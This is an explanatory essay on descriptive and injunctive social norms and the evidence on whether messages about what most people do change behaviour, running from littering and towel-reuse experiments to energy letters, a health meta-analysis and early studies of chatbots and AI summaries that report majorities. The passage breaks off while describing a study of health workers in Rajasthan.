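# When AI systems tell people what most people believe or do

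## What is a descriptive norm, and when does an AI system report one?

People often decide what to do, and sometimes what to think, partly by looking at others. Social scientists study this as part of social norms, the informal rules and regularities of conduct in a group. Nobody can observe a whole nation or profession, so people learn most of what they know about large groups second-hand, from friends, newspapers, polls and now AI systems. Chatbots answer questions about what people usually do, and shopping sites use language models to condense thousands of reviews into a paragraph. Here, a *report* is an AI system's statement of what most members of some group believe or do, whether the statement cites a source, comes from a summary or is a guess. A report may also change the opinion or conduct it describes, because people adjust to what they believe about others.

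The concepts for thinking about this are older than chatbots. They come from psychology and philosophy, and the experiments behind them involved no AI.

### What people do and what people approve of

*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes two meanings of the word "norm". A *descriptive norm* is what people in a group commonly do, and an *injunctive norm* is what they approve or disapprove of. If most drivers on a road go slightly over the limit, that is the descriptive norm there, whatever they think of speeding. If office workers frown on colleagues who leave dirty cups in the sink, that is an injunctive norm, even if most of them leave cups there themselves.

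A descriptive norm is what most people do, and an injunctive norm is what most people approve of. The two are easy to confuse because people mostly do what they approve of. Cialdini and colleagues argued that they influence people differently. People take the fact that everyone does something as evidence that it is probably sensible, while approval and disapproval influence them through the prospect of social reward and punishment.

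To separate the two, the psychologists tucked a large handbill under the windscreen wiper of each car in a hospital parking garage and watched whether returning visitors, 139 of them, dropped it on the ground. Every two hours they switched between a floor they had cleaned and one they had strewn with rubbish. In the clean garage 11% of visitors littered, and in the dirty one 41% did. Because the conditions alternated, disapproval of littering was presumably much the same in both, but earlier visitors seemed to have behaved differently.

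Another explanation is that one more handbill does little harm to a floor already covered in them. To help separate this from imitation, in half the trials an accomplice walked past and dropped a handbill, which drew the visitor's attention to the floor. Littering then rose from 32% to 54% on the dirty floor but fell from 14% to 6% on the clean one, a fall that neither explanation would predict. The fall was not statistically significant on its own, and later work gives some reason to doubt it. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching chapter from an open-science group, reports that a 2021 replication again found that the state of the surroundings influenced littering, but that even a single piece of litter could lead people to break the rule. The finding that people litter more on a dirty floor therefore seems sound, but there is weaker evidence that a single handbill makes people tidier.

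The term "descriptive norm" can cover beliefs as well as behavior. For example, it is a descriptive norm that most residents of a town expect the factory to close. With moral and political opinions, though, it is harder to separate what people believe from what they approve of. "Most people oppose the new law" describes a common belief, and that belief is itself a disapproval. Many reports an AI system might make are of this mixed kind.

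Every norm also has a *reference group*, the people whose conduct or opinion it describes. A student who drinks four nights a week may be typical of the rugby club but unusual in the university, so whether "Most students drink less than you" is true depends on which students the speaker means.

A statement about a norm can work as a *nudge*, a change in how choices or facts appear that shifts behaviour without banning any option or changing the incentives. A canteen that moves the fruit to eye level is nudging its customers. An office manager who pins up a notice that most staff wash their own cups is also nudging them, if the notice changes what they do (there is a large literature on how much such messages achieve). A nudge doesn't have to be intentional, so a chatbot's passing remark about what most people do could have the same effect as the notice.

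### Following a norm on condition that others do

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014) that facts about other people can change what someone does because people follow many norms conditionally. For example, a flatmate cleans the shared bathroom as long as the others seem to be doing it too, and stops when they stop.

Her definition of a social norm has three parts. People have *empirical expectations* when they believe that enough of the relevant group follows the norm. They have *normative expectations* when they believe that enough of the group thinks one ought to follow it, and may punish those who don't. They have a *conditional preference* when they prefer to conform if both expectations hold. A convention, such as shaking hands rather than bowing, requires only that people believe others follow it.

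It follows that a change in expectations can change what people do, even if their tastes and principles stay the same. Bicchieri also points out that people differ in how many others they count as "enough", and that a person's conduct depends on whether they *believe* that threshold has been reached. If two households suppose that 30% of their neighbours do something and are then told that 40% do, one may start doing it while the other does not.

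The account excludes behavior that doesn't depend on what others do. People brush their teeth without caring how many others do, so a statistic about tooth-brushing should have little effect on them. Moral commitments are also supposed to be unconditional. Bicchieri's test is whether other people's behavior works as an excuse. Someone can reasonably excuse not paying dues by saying "nobody else pays their dues," but a soldier can't excuse an atrocity by saying "all the other soldiers did it."

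A normative expectation is a *second-order belief*, a belief about what other people believe. For example, Anna thinks her colleagues consider it rude to leave before six. She and everyone else in the office may be wrong about this, and all stay late because of an opinion none of them holds. This is *pluralistic ignorance*, in which many members of a group misjudge what the group privately thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a 1972 study by Dawes in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords estimated that only half of other landlords would be.

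Bicchieri explains how a group gets stuck like this. Its members can see one another's conduct but cannot speak freely about it, so each conforms reluctantly while assuming that everyone else is sincere. A trustworthy outside report of what the group really thinks could in principle free them, but Bicchieri adds that people must believe both the report and that others will change their behavior.

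Other philosophers define norms more strictly. On the account of Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets beside Bicchieri's, a norm exists only if a significant share of the group holds the relevant attitude and a significant share *knows* this. Since nobody can know something false, believing a false report would not be enough to create a norm on this account, whereas for Bicchieri the expectations are enough, whether or not they are true. The two accounts differ mostly over what to call a norm, and both allow that a mistaken belief about others could change behaviour.

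### Five ways to state a majority

AI systems arrive at reports by quite different routes, and the routes differ in how much contact they have with the people described.

The most direct way for an AI system to report a descriptive norm is to cite a poll, which records how a sample of people answered a question. The system can still misquote the figure, use an old one, or attribute it to the wrong group, but a user can check the survey.

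A system can also write "most people" without citing a source. The user then can't tell whether the claim is based on a survey in the model's training data, many magazine columns, or nothing in particular.

AI systems also summarize what people have written, such as product reviews, comment threads and forum discussions. A familiar example is Amazon's "Customers say" feature, a generated paragraph on what reviewers liked and disliked, which researchers have also used to study shoppers. These summaries are based on real statements, but only from people who chose to write. "Customers say the zip breaks" is a claim about reviewers, and most people who buy a jacket never review it.

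AI systems are less often used to draft consensus statements. Members of a group write down their opinions on, say, a new bus lane, and the system drafts a text that as many of them as possible could accept. The draft may match no one's original opinion, so it is closer to a proposal than to a measurement. The group can vote on the draft and reject it, an advantage the other uses usually lack.

Finally, a system can predict opinion without surveying anyone. For example, a researcher has a language model answer a questionnaire as a retired teacher from Ohio, then as a young electrician from Texas, and so on through a few hundred imagined people, and adds up the answers. The result looks like a poll, with percentages and subgroups, but no real person answered the questions. The percentages may be close to the truth or far off, and readers can't tell which from the percentages alone.

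### Is it normal to check your partner's phone?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is normal to check someone else's phone. This case is useful because people do it in secret. Someone who wonders whether others leave dirty cups can look in the sink, but someone who wonders about checking phones has little to go on except what they hear. The word "normal" also has an ambiguity that matters here, since it can mean either common or acceptable.

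One possible answer gives a sourced figure. Vogels and Anderson (2020), in *Dating and Relationships in the Digital Age*, reported a Pew Research Center survey of 4,860 US adults from October 2019. Of those with a partner, 34% said they had looked through that partner's phone without the partner's knowledge. A chatbot that quotes this figure makes a claim about what a specific group admitted to at a specific time, which probably understates what they did. The figure doesn't show whether the practice is acceptable, but the user may still take it that way. Bicchieri describes an ingrained tendency to move from what is to what ought to be, and a person who recently looked through a partner's phone could easily treat "a third of people do it" as an excuse.

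In the same survey, seven in ten adults said such checking was rarely or never acceptable. Among partnered people who thought it unacceptable, about one in five had done it, so the descriptive and injunctive facts differ even within individuals. An answer that gave only the 34% and an answer that gave only the 70% would both be accurate, but they would leave quite different impressions.

The choice of reference group matters as much. In the Pew data, the share who had looked was 52% among partnered adults aged 18 to 29 and 13% among those aged 65 and over. A 2019 YouGov poll found 19% among Americans. Part of the gap between that figure and Pew's 34% of partnered adults comes from counting people without partners. Pew classed 69% of adults as partnered, so its 34% amounts to about 23% of all adults, which is not far from YouGov's number. A Dutch survey from March 2026, commissioned by the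 company Swappie and described in iPhoned's *Stiekem in de telefoon van je partner kijken?* (2026), found one in five overall and one in three among people under 34. A chatbot could cite a source for telling a 25-year-old American either that about half of partnered people that age do this or that about one in five Americans do.

A chatbot might instead answer, without a source, that "most people have a look at some point." This doesn't specify which people. According to the Pew figures, it is wrong for partnered adults as a whole and arguable for the youngest group. It is also a more permissive hint about how to behave than the sourced answer, because it implies that people who don't look are unusual. The claim that "most people think it's wrong" would have sounded just as confident and been correct, at least for the United States in 2019.

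A third chatbot summarises forum posts. It might write that many users describe checking a partner's phone after weeks of suspicion, and that most of them wish they hadn't. This describes only people who posted their stories, but a user will probably read it as describing people in general and conclude that checking ends in regret. YouGov found that 73% of those who had gone through a partner's phone did not say they regretted it. The summary could accurately describe the forum posts and still mislead the user about people in general.

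In the last answer, the chatbot writes that looking without asking can damage trust and that it would be better to raise whatever is causing the worry. It openly presents this as advice about right conduct and claims nothing about other people, and the user can argue with the advice on its merits. But the answer leaves a fair factual question unanswered. The number might have helped someone who asked because they felt like a freak for having looked.

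The advice shows how easily chatbots switch between giving a view ("It is a breach of trust") and reporting one ("most people regard it as a breach of trust"). Only the second statement can be checked against a survey, and it doesn't commit the system to a view. A system may use it to avoid taking sides, but the user may still take it as the system's own judgment.

Expert consensus is a different kind of evidence from what most people believe or do. If most cardiologists recommend a drug, that is evidence about the drug, because cardiologists have studied the trials, whereas most patients taking it is mainly evidence about patients. "Most people believe" and "most experts believe" therefore give a reader different reasons to agree, but they are worded similarly, and systems that summarise articles can confuse them. The iPhoned piece contains both a survey of 1,000 Dutch people and the opinions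 of two relationship therapists, who attribute phone-checking to insecurity and think some privacy is healthy. A summary that said "experts agree" would wrongly present the two therapists' opinions as a consensus.

A popular majority can change what people expect of each other, even where it is poor evidence about the matter itself. This raises the question of whether a report of that majority changes the people who read it, and whether it changes them more or less because an AI system produced it. A report may also become true because people act on it, as in Bicchieri's example, where people who all expect a market crash sell their shares and so cause the crash. If reports can have these effects, a practical question is whether an AI system should make such reports.

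## Why do messages about the majority change people, and by how much?

Almost everything researchers know about how people respond to hearing what most others do comes from experiments without AI. For example, researchers put a figure about other people on a bathroom sign or in a letter, then count towels or read electricity meters. These experiments measure the effect of the message itself, leaving open whether it matters who or what delivers it. Other researchers have had trouble repeating some of the best-known results.

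### Three reasons to go along

People may follow a majority because they think it knows something. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, in a 1955 paper on conformity, called this *informational influence*: following others because one takes their view as evidence of what is true or good. A tourist who picks the full restaurant over the empty one next door is influenced in this way. Deutsch and Gerard contrasted it with *normative influence*, which is following others in order to be accepted or to avoid disapproval, as when someone bored by a speech claps because everyone else is clapping. (The name is unlucky, since a descriptive norm can influence people in either way.)

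Students in one experiment had to say which of several lines matched another in length, after hearing other people give plainly wrong answers. Those who answered anonymously still went along with the errors sometimes, but less often than those who answered face to face. Conformity rose sharply when the group could win a prize for accuracy. The drop under anonymity points to normative influence, since people can't disapprove of someone for an answer they can't trace. At least part of the remaining conformity was presumably informational.

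If informational influence is at work, a message about the majority should most affect people who are unsure what to do, and it should affect them more when the figure surprises them. It should also work in private. Normative influence should be strongest when others can see what a person does and the person cares what they think, and it should have little effect in private.

A third route is the tendency Bicchieri describes to treat what is common as right. Björn Lindström and colleagues tested it in 2018 in nine experiments, in which people judged players who behaved generously or selfishly in a game. People rated either kind of behavior as more moral, and less deserving of punishment, when it was common among the players than when it was rare. The researchers called this the "common is moral" heuristic. In a related 2017 study, Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe asked people for the normal amount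 of various activities, such as watching television. The answers tended to fall between what people thought was average and what they thought was ideal, so people seem to combine the two ideas when they judge what is normal.

If a message works by this route, it should be able to soften a moral judgment even when nobody is watching and the figure has no bearing on the consequences of the act. This should also hold for bad conduct. A person who hears that most colleagues pad their expenses might come to think padding is less wrong, without thinking it any wiser or fearing what the colleagues would say.

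All three can operate at once, so we can't tell which of them led a hotel guest to reuse a towel just by observing that the guest did. Asking people doesn't help much either. Nolan, Schultz and colleagues (2008), in *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected*, surveyed 810 Californians about saving energy. Respondents rated other people's behaviour as the least important influence on their own decisions, yet their beliefs about other people predicted what they did better than the other beliefs in the survey. This correlation could arise because people who save energy assume that their neighbours do too. But in a field experiment from the same paper, a message about other people changed behaviour more than messages giving other reasons to conserve.

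### Three-quarters of guests reuse their towels

The best-known experiment on such messages took place in a mid-priced hotel in the American Southwest. In *A Room with a Viewpoint*, Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius (2008) randomly assigned one of two signs to each of 190 bathrooms. One sign asked guests to reuse their towels to help save the environment. The other asked them to join their fellow guests in doing so and added that almost 75% took part when asked. Over 80 days, room attendants noted whether guests who stayed at least two nights reused a towel on the first day they could. The reuse rate was 35.1% with the environmental sign and 44.1% with the majority sign, a difference right at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

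The sign said 75% of guests reused their towels, yet attendants recorded only 44% doing so in rooms with that sign. The 75% came from the company that supplies such signs to hotels, and it counted anyone who reused a towel at any point in a stay. The attendants looked only at the first eligible day and ignored towels on door hooks, so they probably missed many guests who meant to take part.

A second experiment at the same hotel compared the environmental sign with four majority signs, which attributed the 75% to different groups: guests of the hotel, citizens, men and women, or guests who had stayed in that room. Reuse was 44.5% with the majority signs combined and 37.2% with the environmental sign. The same-room sign did best, at 49.3%, while the other three averaged 42.8%. Yet when the researchers asked a separate group of 53 people how much each identity mattered to them, being a guest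 in a particular room mattered least.

None of the three mechanisms easily explains this. Earlier guests in room 313 know no more about towels than guests across the corridor, and they will never find out what the present guest did. Goldstein and colleagues offered two guesses. People may have learned that local habits are usually the better guide and apply that lesson even where it makes no sense, or they may feel a bond with anyone who shares something unusual with them. The signs attributed the room's figure to an autumn 2003 study that the researchers call "ostensible", so the effect, if it is real, did not depend on a real measurement.

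Studies in other hotels cast doubt on whether the effect is real. *Using normative social influence to promote conservation among hotel guests* (Schultz, Khazian and Zaleski, 2008) tested signs at an American holiday resort, with almost 400 observations per condition. A sign with only the descriptive norm did no better than a control. Reuse rose only when the sign added an injunctive norm, that many guests thought conserving energy was important. In Austria and Switzerland, another team found that guests used fewer towels when the sign described previous guests in the same room than when it described guests across the hotel. Taken together, though, the two majority signs had no clear advantage over a plain environmental appeal.

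Bohner and Schlüter's *A Room with a Viewpoint Revisited* (2014) reports the closest replications, run in two German hotels. In the larger hotel (724 observations), 81.9% of guests reused a towel under the majority signs and 83.7% under the environmental sign. The same-room sign did significantly worse than the hotel-wide one, the reverse of the American result. In the smaller hotel, 64.3% reused towels in the week before any sign went up and 79.6% afterwards. The environmental sign had the highest rate there, 93.3%, but from only 30 observations. Signs seemed to increase reuse, but mentioning the majority did not increase it further.

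The German guests probably didn't already know that most people reuse towels. Before the experiment, Bohner and Schlüter asked 64 local adults to guess the figure, and the average guess was 46%, well below the 75% claimed in the message. The researchers suggest that guests who already care about the environment may look at the reasons for an action and pay less attention to how many others do it. Reuse was also above 80%, which left little room for any sign to do better than another.

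Statisticians then argued over what the towel studies show when combined. One team merged the guests from seven studies into a single data set and calculated that the results were 37 times more probable if majority signs work than if they don't. *Bayes Factors From Pooled Data Are No Substitute for Bayesian Meta-Analysis* (Carlsson, Schimmack and colleagues, 2017) showed that merging guests this way distorts the answer, because hotels differ in how many guests reuse towels anyway and in how many saw each sign. For example, adding the third study to the first two raised the estimated effect, even though the third study had found a smaller effect than either.

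Combining the studies properly brought the ratio down to between 7 and 12, assuming that signs have exactly the same effect in every hotel. If the effect varies somewhat between hotels, as the German results make likely, the evidence is inconclusive. Carlsson and colleagues found no indication that disappointing hotel results had gone unpublished. By their average estimate, the signs would raise a reuse rate of 35% to about 40%, roughly half the original nine-point gain.

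### The neighbours' electricity

A guest in a towel experiment either complies or doesn't, but electricity use varies by degree, so some people learn from a message about the average that they use too much, and others that they could use more. Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007) studied both groups in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*. They read the meters of 290 homes in San Marcos, California, and hung notes on the doors giving each household's recent use, the neighbourhood average and some tips for saving energy. For a random half of the homes, they also drew a smiling face on the note if the household was below the average and a frowning face if it was above.

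| Use at the start | Note on the door | Before (kWh a day) | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Comparison only | 21.47 | 20.25 | −1.22 |
| Above average | Comparison and frowning face | 20.63 | 18.91 | −1.72 |
| Below average | Comparison only | 10.38 | 11.27 | +0.89 |
| Below average | Comparison and smiling face | 10.34 | 10.58 | +0.24 |

Heavy users cut back. Light users who saw only the comparison used almost 9% more electricity. This is a *boomerang effect*, in which a norm message worsens the behaviour of people who were already doing better than the norm. Light users who also got a smiling face showed only a small rise, which was not statistically significant. Schultz and colleagues concluded that a descriptive norm moves people towards it whether they start above or below it, and that a sign of approval prevents this shift among those who are already doing well.

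Every home in the San Marcos study got a note, so there was no group without one for comparison. A household's use varies, and some homes with low readings in one fortnight will have been empty for a holiday. Their use goes up again when the residents return, with or without a note. Yu and Chen (2015) point out in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology studies* that extreme first measurements tend to move towards the average at the next one, and that researchers can mistake this for conformity. Regression to the mean would lower heavy users' readings and raise light users' readings, which is the pattern in San Marcos.

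Regression to the mean can't explain a difference between light users who got a smiling face and those who didn't, because the researchers assigned the faces at random. The difference was 0.65 kWh a day, which I calculate from the published figures to be about 1.4 times its standard error, short of the usual threshold of two. At the final meter reading three weeks later, the difference was 0.88 kWh and just about reached the threshold, after the researchers had left out 41 households that crossed the average in between. There is some evidence that the smiling face made a difference, but not much.

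*The power of regression to the mean* (2015) reports two later, fairer tests of the boomerang effect. Researchers sorted students by how much fruit they ate in one study and by how many unhealthy snacks they ate in the other, then gave half of each group feedback about the norm and the other half none. The feedback had no effect in either study compared with no feedback. Kuang, Delea and colleagues (2020), in *Do descriptive norms messaging interventions backfire?*, set out plans for a systematic review because existing studies had conflicting results. In one study they cite, students who drank less than the typical student did not drink more after learning the norm.

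Two entrepreneurs turned the San Marcos notes into a business, Opower, which launched in 2008. It sends households letters that compare their energy use with that of similar homes nearby, with a mark of approval for low users and advice on saving energy. The letters reached more than 60 million households by 2018, according to Schultz and colleagues in their look back at the experiment that year. Opower at first sent letters to only a random selection of each utility's customers, which gave researchers the control group that San Marcos lacked.

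*Social norms and energy conservation* (Allcott, 2011) analysed these trials across 600,000 American households. The letters cut electricity use by 2.0% on average, about what a short-run price rise of 11 to 20% would achieve. The tenth of households that had used the most cut back by 6.3%, and the tenth that had used the least by 0.3%. The comparison does seem to matter, since it gives heavy users the most reason to change. J-PAL's *Opower*, a summary of the trials by a research centre that promotes randomised evaluations, reports savings of between 1.4% and 3.3% at each of twelve utilities and finds that no group, including the lightest users, increased its consumption.

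Allcott's results give little support to the idea, suggested by the San Marcos study, that the marks of approval prevented a boomerang. Allcott compared households just on either side of the line between two approval categories. They used almost the same amount of electricity but got different marks, so any later difference in their use could be attributed to the marks. There was no significant difference.

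Schultz and colleagues describe a reanalysis by two economists, Costa and Kahn, which divided households by politics and found that the letters did lead some conservative households to use more electricity. These were heavy users who gave nothing to environmental organisations and didn't pay for renewable energy. They may not have wanted to resemble their thrifty neighbours. This would be expected from normative influence, since people seek acceptance from some groups and distance from others.

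The two per cent saving is the effect of the whole letter, including the tips and the reminder that electricity costs money. The timing suggests that the reminder accounted for much of the saving. At one utility with daily meter readings, J-PAL notes, households cut their use in the week a letter arrived and then drifted back until the next one. In an earlier analysis of 80,000 Minnesota households, *Social Norms and Energy Conservation*, Allcott (2009) also found that the effect faded among households that got letters only once a quarter. A household that had learned something lasting about its neighbours would have less reason to drift back. After two years, though, part of the habit remained. In the trials that Allcott and Rogers (2014) followed, households that stopped getting letters kept roughly half of the saving.

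Even these very large trials overstated the effect at first. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, had data from 111 trials with 8.6 million households and used the first ten to predict the results of the rest. The predictions were substantially too high, though nobody had hidden a result. Utilities in environmentally minded areas had signed up early, and their customers responded more. The utilities had also started with heavy users.

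### What Saudi men thought other Saudi men thought

The effects look considerably larger in a Saudi study that corrected beliefs about other people's opinions, rather than about their conduct as in the hotel and household studies. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) describes an experiment with about 500 young married men in Riyadh, who attended sessions of around 30 men from the same neighbourhood. The researchers asked each man privately whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, and then how many of the others in the room he thought would agree. Close to nine in ten agreed, but most of the men underestimated how many of the others did.

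In this form of pluralistic ignorance, a man who doesn't mind his wife working may still refuse to help her look for a job if he thinks the neighbours would disapprove. The researchers told a random half of the men how many in their session had really agreed. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of those who had heard the true figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others.

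Three to five months later, about 16% of wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with about 6% in the other group, and about 6% had been to an interview, compared with 1%. The difference in how many had such a job was small and may have been due to chance.

Normative influence explains this best. The men already held the opinion, so the figure gave them little new evidence about whether women should work, but it changed what they expected their neighbours to say. Bicchieri's account predicts that a trustworthy outside statement could free a group from such a trap, and one apparently did here. However, this is one study in one city, on a question where law and opinion were already changing quickly. The message was also unusually hard to doubt, because the men had just watched one another fill in the survey.

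### Eighty-nine health trials

The strongest evidence against majority messages comes from public health, where officials have used them for two decades. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues, 2025) covers 89 randomised trials with 85,759 participants aged 16 and over in developed countries. The topics of the messages included diet, cancer screening, vaccination, alcohol, exercise and doctors' prescribing.

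The reviewers converted every result to Cohen's *d* so that they could compare outcomes as different as fruit portions and screening appointments. Cohen's *d* is the difference between the average for people who got the message and the average for people who didn't, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ regardless of the message. The average effect was *d* = 0.14 (rounded to 0.1 in the abstract). This means that a randomly chosen person who got the message has about a 54% chance of doing better than a randomly chosen person who didn't, where 50% would mean no effect. For a yes-or-no outcome such as attending an appointment, it is roughly equivalent to attendance rising from 50% to 56%.

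Results varied widely between studies. Four studies found large benefits, and 18 found effects slightly or somewhat below zero. In one trial, letters telling British doctors how their prescribing compared with other practices had an effect of 0.19, but two later trials of a similar idea found an effect of 0.00. Women in the London borough of Hillingdon got a text message saying that 7 out of 10 women there had taken part in cervical screening the year before. It made almost no difference (*d* = 0.01).

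The average also depends on which trials are published. Small trials are noisy, so if all of them were available, their results would scatter about evenly above and below the true effect. In this collection the small trials leaned heavily towards success, which suggests that many unsuccessful trials were never published. Papakonstantinou and colleagues corrected for this with robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which fits many statistical models to the same results. Some models assume that the messages have no average effect and others that they have one, and some assume that successful trials were more likely to be published. The method weights each model by how well it accounts for the data, then averages their estimates.

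After the correction, the average effect was 0.01, with a plausible range from 0.00 to 0.09. Messages that stated what most people do and messages that compared the reader personally with others had similar effects, with no type clearly better than the rest. The medium and the health topic made no clear difference either. The reviewers concluded that norm messages don't improve health behaviour and that public health should try something else. They point out that the effect in an earlier meta-analysis of nudges in general also disappeared after correction.

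*Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, an undated post on Replication Index, criticizes the correction because it can shrink a real effect twice. The blog belongs to Ulrich Schimmack, who also worked on the towel reanalysis. The models that allow an effect assume that small effects are likelier than large ones, which lowers their estimate when the data are weak. The method then averages that estimate with models that fix the effect at exactly zero. In the post's example, a true effect of 0.20 becomes 0.10 and then 0.05. The post is about the method, not this review, but any correction here also depends on assumptions about the missing trials, because nobody can see them.

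When Papakonstantinou and colleagues kept only the trials with a low risk of bias in their review, the uncorrected average rose to 0.19. If poor studies had produced the positive average, leaving them out should have lowered it. The reviewers say this needs further investigation. Unpublished failures could still explain the positive average, because a well-run trial can be published for its good result as easily as a poorly run one.

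Although the average effect is near zero, the corrected analysis still found that true effects varied from study to study, with a standard deviation of 0.17. If those effects follow a bell curve centered on 0.01, about three messages in ten have an effect above 0.1, and about a quarter do at least that much harm. The review gives no way to tell in advance which messages will help and which will do harm.

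The review's main limitation is that the trials measured so little. Norm messages are supposed to work by correcting a mistaken belief about other people, yet only 10 of the 89 studies asked participants beforehand what they believed, and only 17 checked that participants had noticed or understood the message. A leaflet that nobody read, or that told people what they already knew, therefore still counts as a failure of norm messaging. Only four studies tested a message purely about approval, too few to compare with the rest. The reviewers also left out studies of student drinking, where the idea of correcting misperceived norms began, because there are so many that they would have outweighed all the others.

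### How far the findings agree

The three bodies of evidence agree more closely when their results are put on a common scale. The combined towel estimate converts to a *d* of about 0.12, nearly the same as the health average before correction. The two per cent saving in household electricity converts to about 0.04, if homes elsewhere vary as much in their electricity use as those in San Marcos did. That is within the health review's corrected range. The energy trials could detect an effect that small only because they included hundreds of thousands of households. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether a typical one-off message has a small effect or none. None of these large collections supports an effect as large as the original nine-point gain in a single hotel suggested.

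The Saudi effect was much larger, and the obvious explanation is that the men were badly wrong about something that mattered to them. Most health trials can't show whether their readers were wrong about anything. But misperception isn't enough by itself, since the Germans Bohner and Schlüter questioned underestimated towel reuse by almost 30 points and the majority signs still had no additional effect. Learning that the neighbours won't look down on your family removes an obstacle to acting, whereas learning that more people reuse their towels than you thought doesn't make it any easier to reuse yours.

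A close reference group probably helps, though the evidence is weaker than the textbooks suggest. The Saudi men heard about others in the same room, and the conservative households seem to have reacted against neighbours they didn't identify with. The cleanest test of closeness is the hotel sign about previous guests in the same room, which did better than a less specific sign in one American hotel and in the Alps, but worse in the larger German one. The effect may depend on whether people care about the group's opinion, and hotel guests probably don't care what the previous occupants of their room think.

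Messages probably also have more effect on people who have no firm view. Informational influence predicts this, and it would fit the German guests, most of whom already reused their towels and who responded best to an appeal about the environment. None of these experiments randomly varied how strong people's attitudes were, so this remains a reasonable guess.

The clearest pattern is that effects varied with the type of outcome researchers measured. Ten of the studies in the health review were about vaccination. In six of them, participants read a message and researchers measured the outcome immediately, with effects from 0.12 to 0.43. The other four sent people letters or leaflets and followed them for three to six months, with effects from −0.09 to 0.00. The groups of people also differed, so the delay may not fully explain the gap. But after reading that most people get the flu jab, it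 is much easier to tick a box than to go and get one. Experiments with opinion polls nearly always measure stated views, so their effects should be larger than effects on behaviour.

Repetition is the least studied of these conditions. Monthly energy letters reduced energy use by half a percentage point more than quarterly ones. In the health review, the largest precisely estimated effect, 0.99, came from the longest intervention, a 15-month statewide media campaign about alcohol in the US. Most of the other trials sent a single message or letter. One campaign is weak evidence, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues list the effect of repeating a message as an open question.

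## Do people follow the majority when an AI reports it?

The hotel signs, energy letters and health leaflets all came from people or organisations. Researchers have only begun to study whether people follow a majority as readily when a chatbot or an automatic summary reports it. Several experiments show that AI systems can change what people think. Very few show that people changed their minds because the AI told them what *others* think, and the two findings are easy to confuse.

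### Separating the crowd from the argument

Suppose a woman who is undecided about a proposed 20 mph limit in her town asks a chatbot about it. The chatbot answers that most residents support the limit and that it would probably prevent some serious accidents. She then decides she is in favour. She may have been persuaded by hearing that most residents support the limit, but also by the point about accidents.

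To test whether people follow a majority reported by an AI, researchers would need to give two groups the same answer, but include a sentence about what most residents think in only one group's version. Any difference in opinion between the groups would then be the effect of that sentence. An experiment without this comparison may still be a good test of persuasion, but it can't show much about the influence of majorities.

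Even that comparison leaves out the AI's own contribution, because the same sentence in a council leaflet might have had the same effect. Measuring the contribution takes two more groups, who read the same two texts from a person or a polling firm. What the AI adds is then a difference between two differences:

*(opinion after the AI's answer with the majority − opinion after the AI's answer without it) − (opinion after the person's answer with the majority − opinion after the person's answer without it)*

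A positive result means that an AI source strengthens the effect of a majority, a negative result means that it weakens the effect, and a result close to zero means that it makes little difference.

I would not trust anyone's guess about whether people are more or less likely to follow a majority when an AI reports it. Informational influence should be stronger if users think the system draws on thousands of sources, and weaker if they suspect it of making up figures. Normative influence may remain even though a chatbot cannot shun anyone. The men in the Saudi experiment worried about their neighbours' disapproval, and they would have had to go on living among those neighbours whoever had reported the figure.

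### A tally of the comments

*Narratives and Perspectives* (Govers, Sew and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to isolating the majority's influence. Its 144 participants saw simulated social media discussions on political topics, with two kinds of AI summary. One gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed, and the other briefly described their arguments. Participants conformed more to the majority when they saw the percentages than when they read the comments alone.

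This comparison deals well with the problem of the AI's own argument. The comments already contain all the reasons for and against, so a percentage adds only a clearer picture of how many people are on each side, which readers could have estimated by scrolling. The tally still had an effect, which suggests that people either estimate badly or give more weight to a majority when someone has counted it for them. A less interesting possibility is that participants who see a number in an experiment suspect they are supposed to use it.

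The written summaries had the opposite effect. They made polarised threads look balanced, and participants then changed their opinions less. For example, if 18 of 20 commenters oppose a cycle lane, a summary might read, "Some users worry about parking, while others welcome safer cycling." Both clauses are accurate, but the reader can't tell that nearly all the commenters oppose the lane. An AI summary can therefore make a majority more or less influential, depending on whether it includes the count, so it makes little sense to ask how AI summaries in general affect conformity.

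According to an unofficial review, CHI 2026 map's *Narratives and Perspectives*, the study used six threads, some civil and some toxic, with comments written by the language model GPT-4.5. The participants were American, and all had the same fixed time to read. These conditions differ from ordinary browsing, where people skim, skip and recognise each other's names. Participants would never meet the commenters, so they had little to gain from being accepted by them. Informational influence, the tendency to treat what is common as right, therefore seems a more likely explanation than normative influence, the tendency to conform to gain acceptance.

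The experiment compared comments with an AI tally to comments without one, so it can show whether the tally influenced people, but not whether it mattered that the tally came from an AI. Websites displayed vote counts long before they had language models, and a plain counter with the same percentages might have influenced people just as much.

AI summaries may also affect what people write in public. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments in simulated social media environments. Participants who saw an AI summary of a thread wrote comments closer in meaning to the summary. This similarity is weak evidence that anyone adopted the majority's opinion, because someone who has just read that a thread is about parking is more likely to write about parking, whichever side they take.

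### Advice from 81% of the health workers nearby

Chatbots can also cite a majority to support practical advice. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, tested this with 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan. These women, known as ASHAs, advise households on pregnancy, vaccination and infant care. They had about 15 years of experience on average, and none had used a chatbot based on a language model. Each looked at four mock-ups of WhatsApp exchanges in which a chatbot answered a health worker's question. About half of the answers were wrong. For each exchange, she said whether she would follow the advice.

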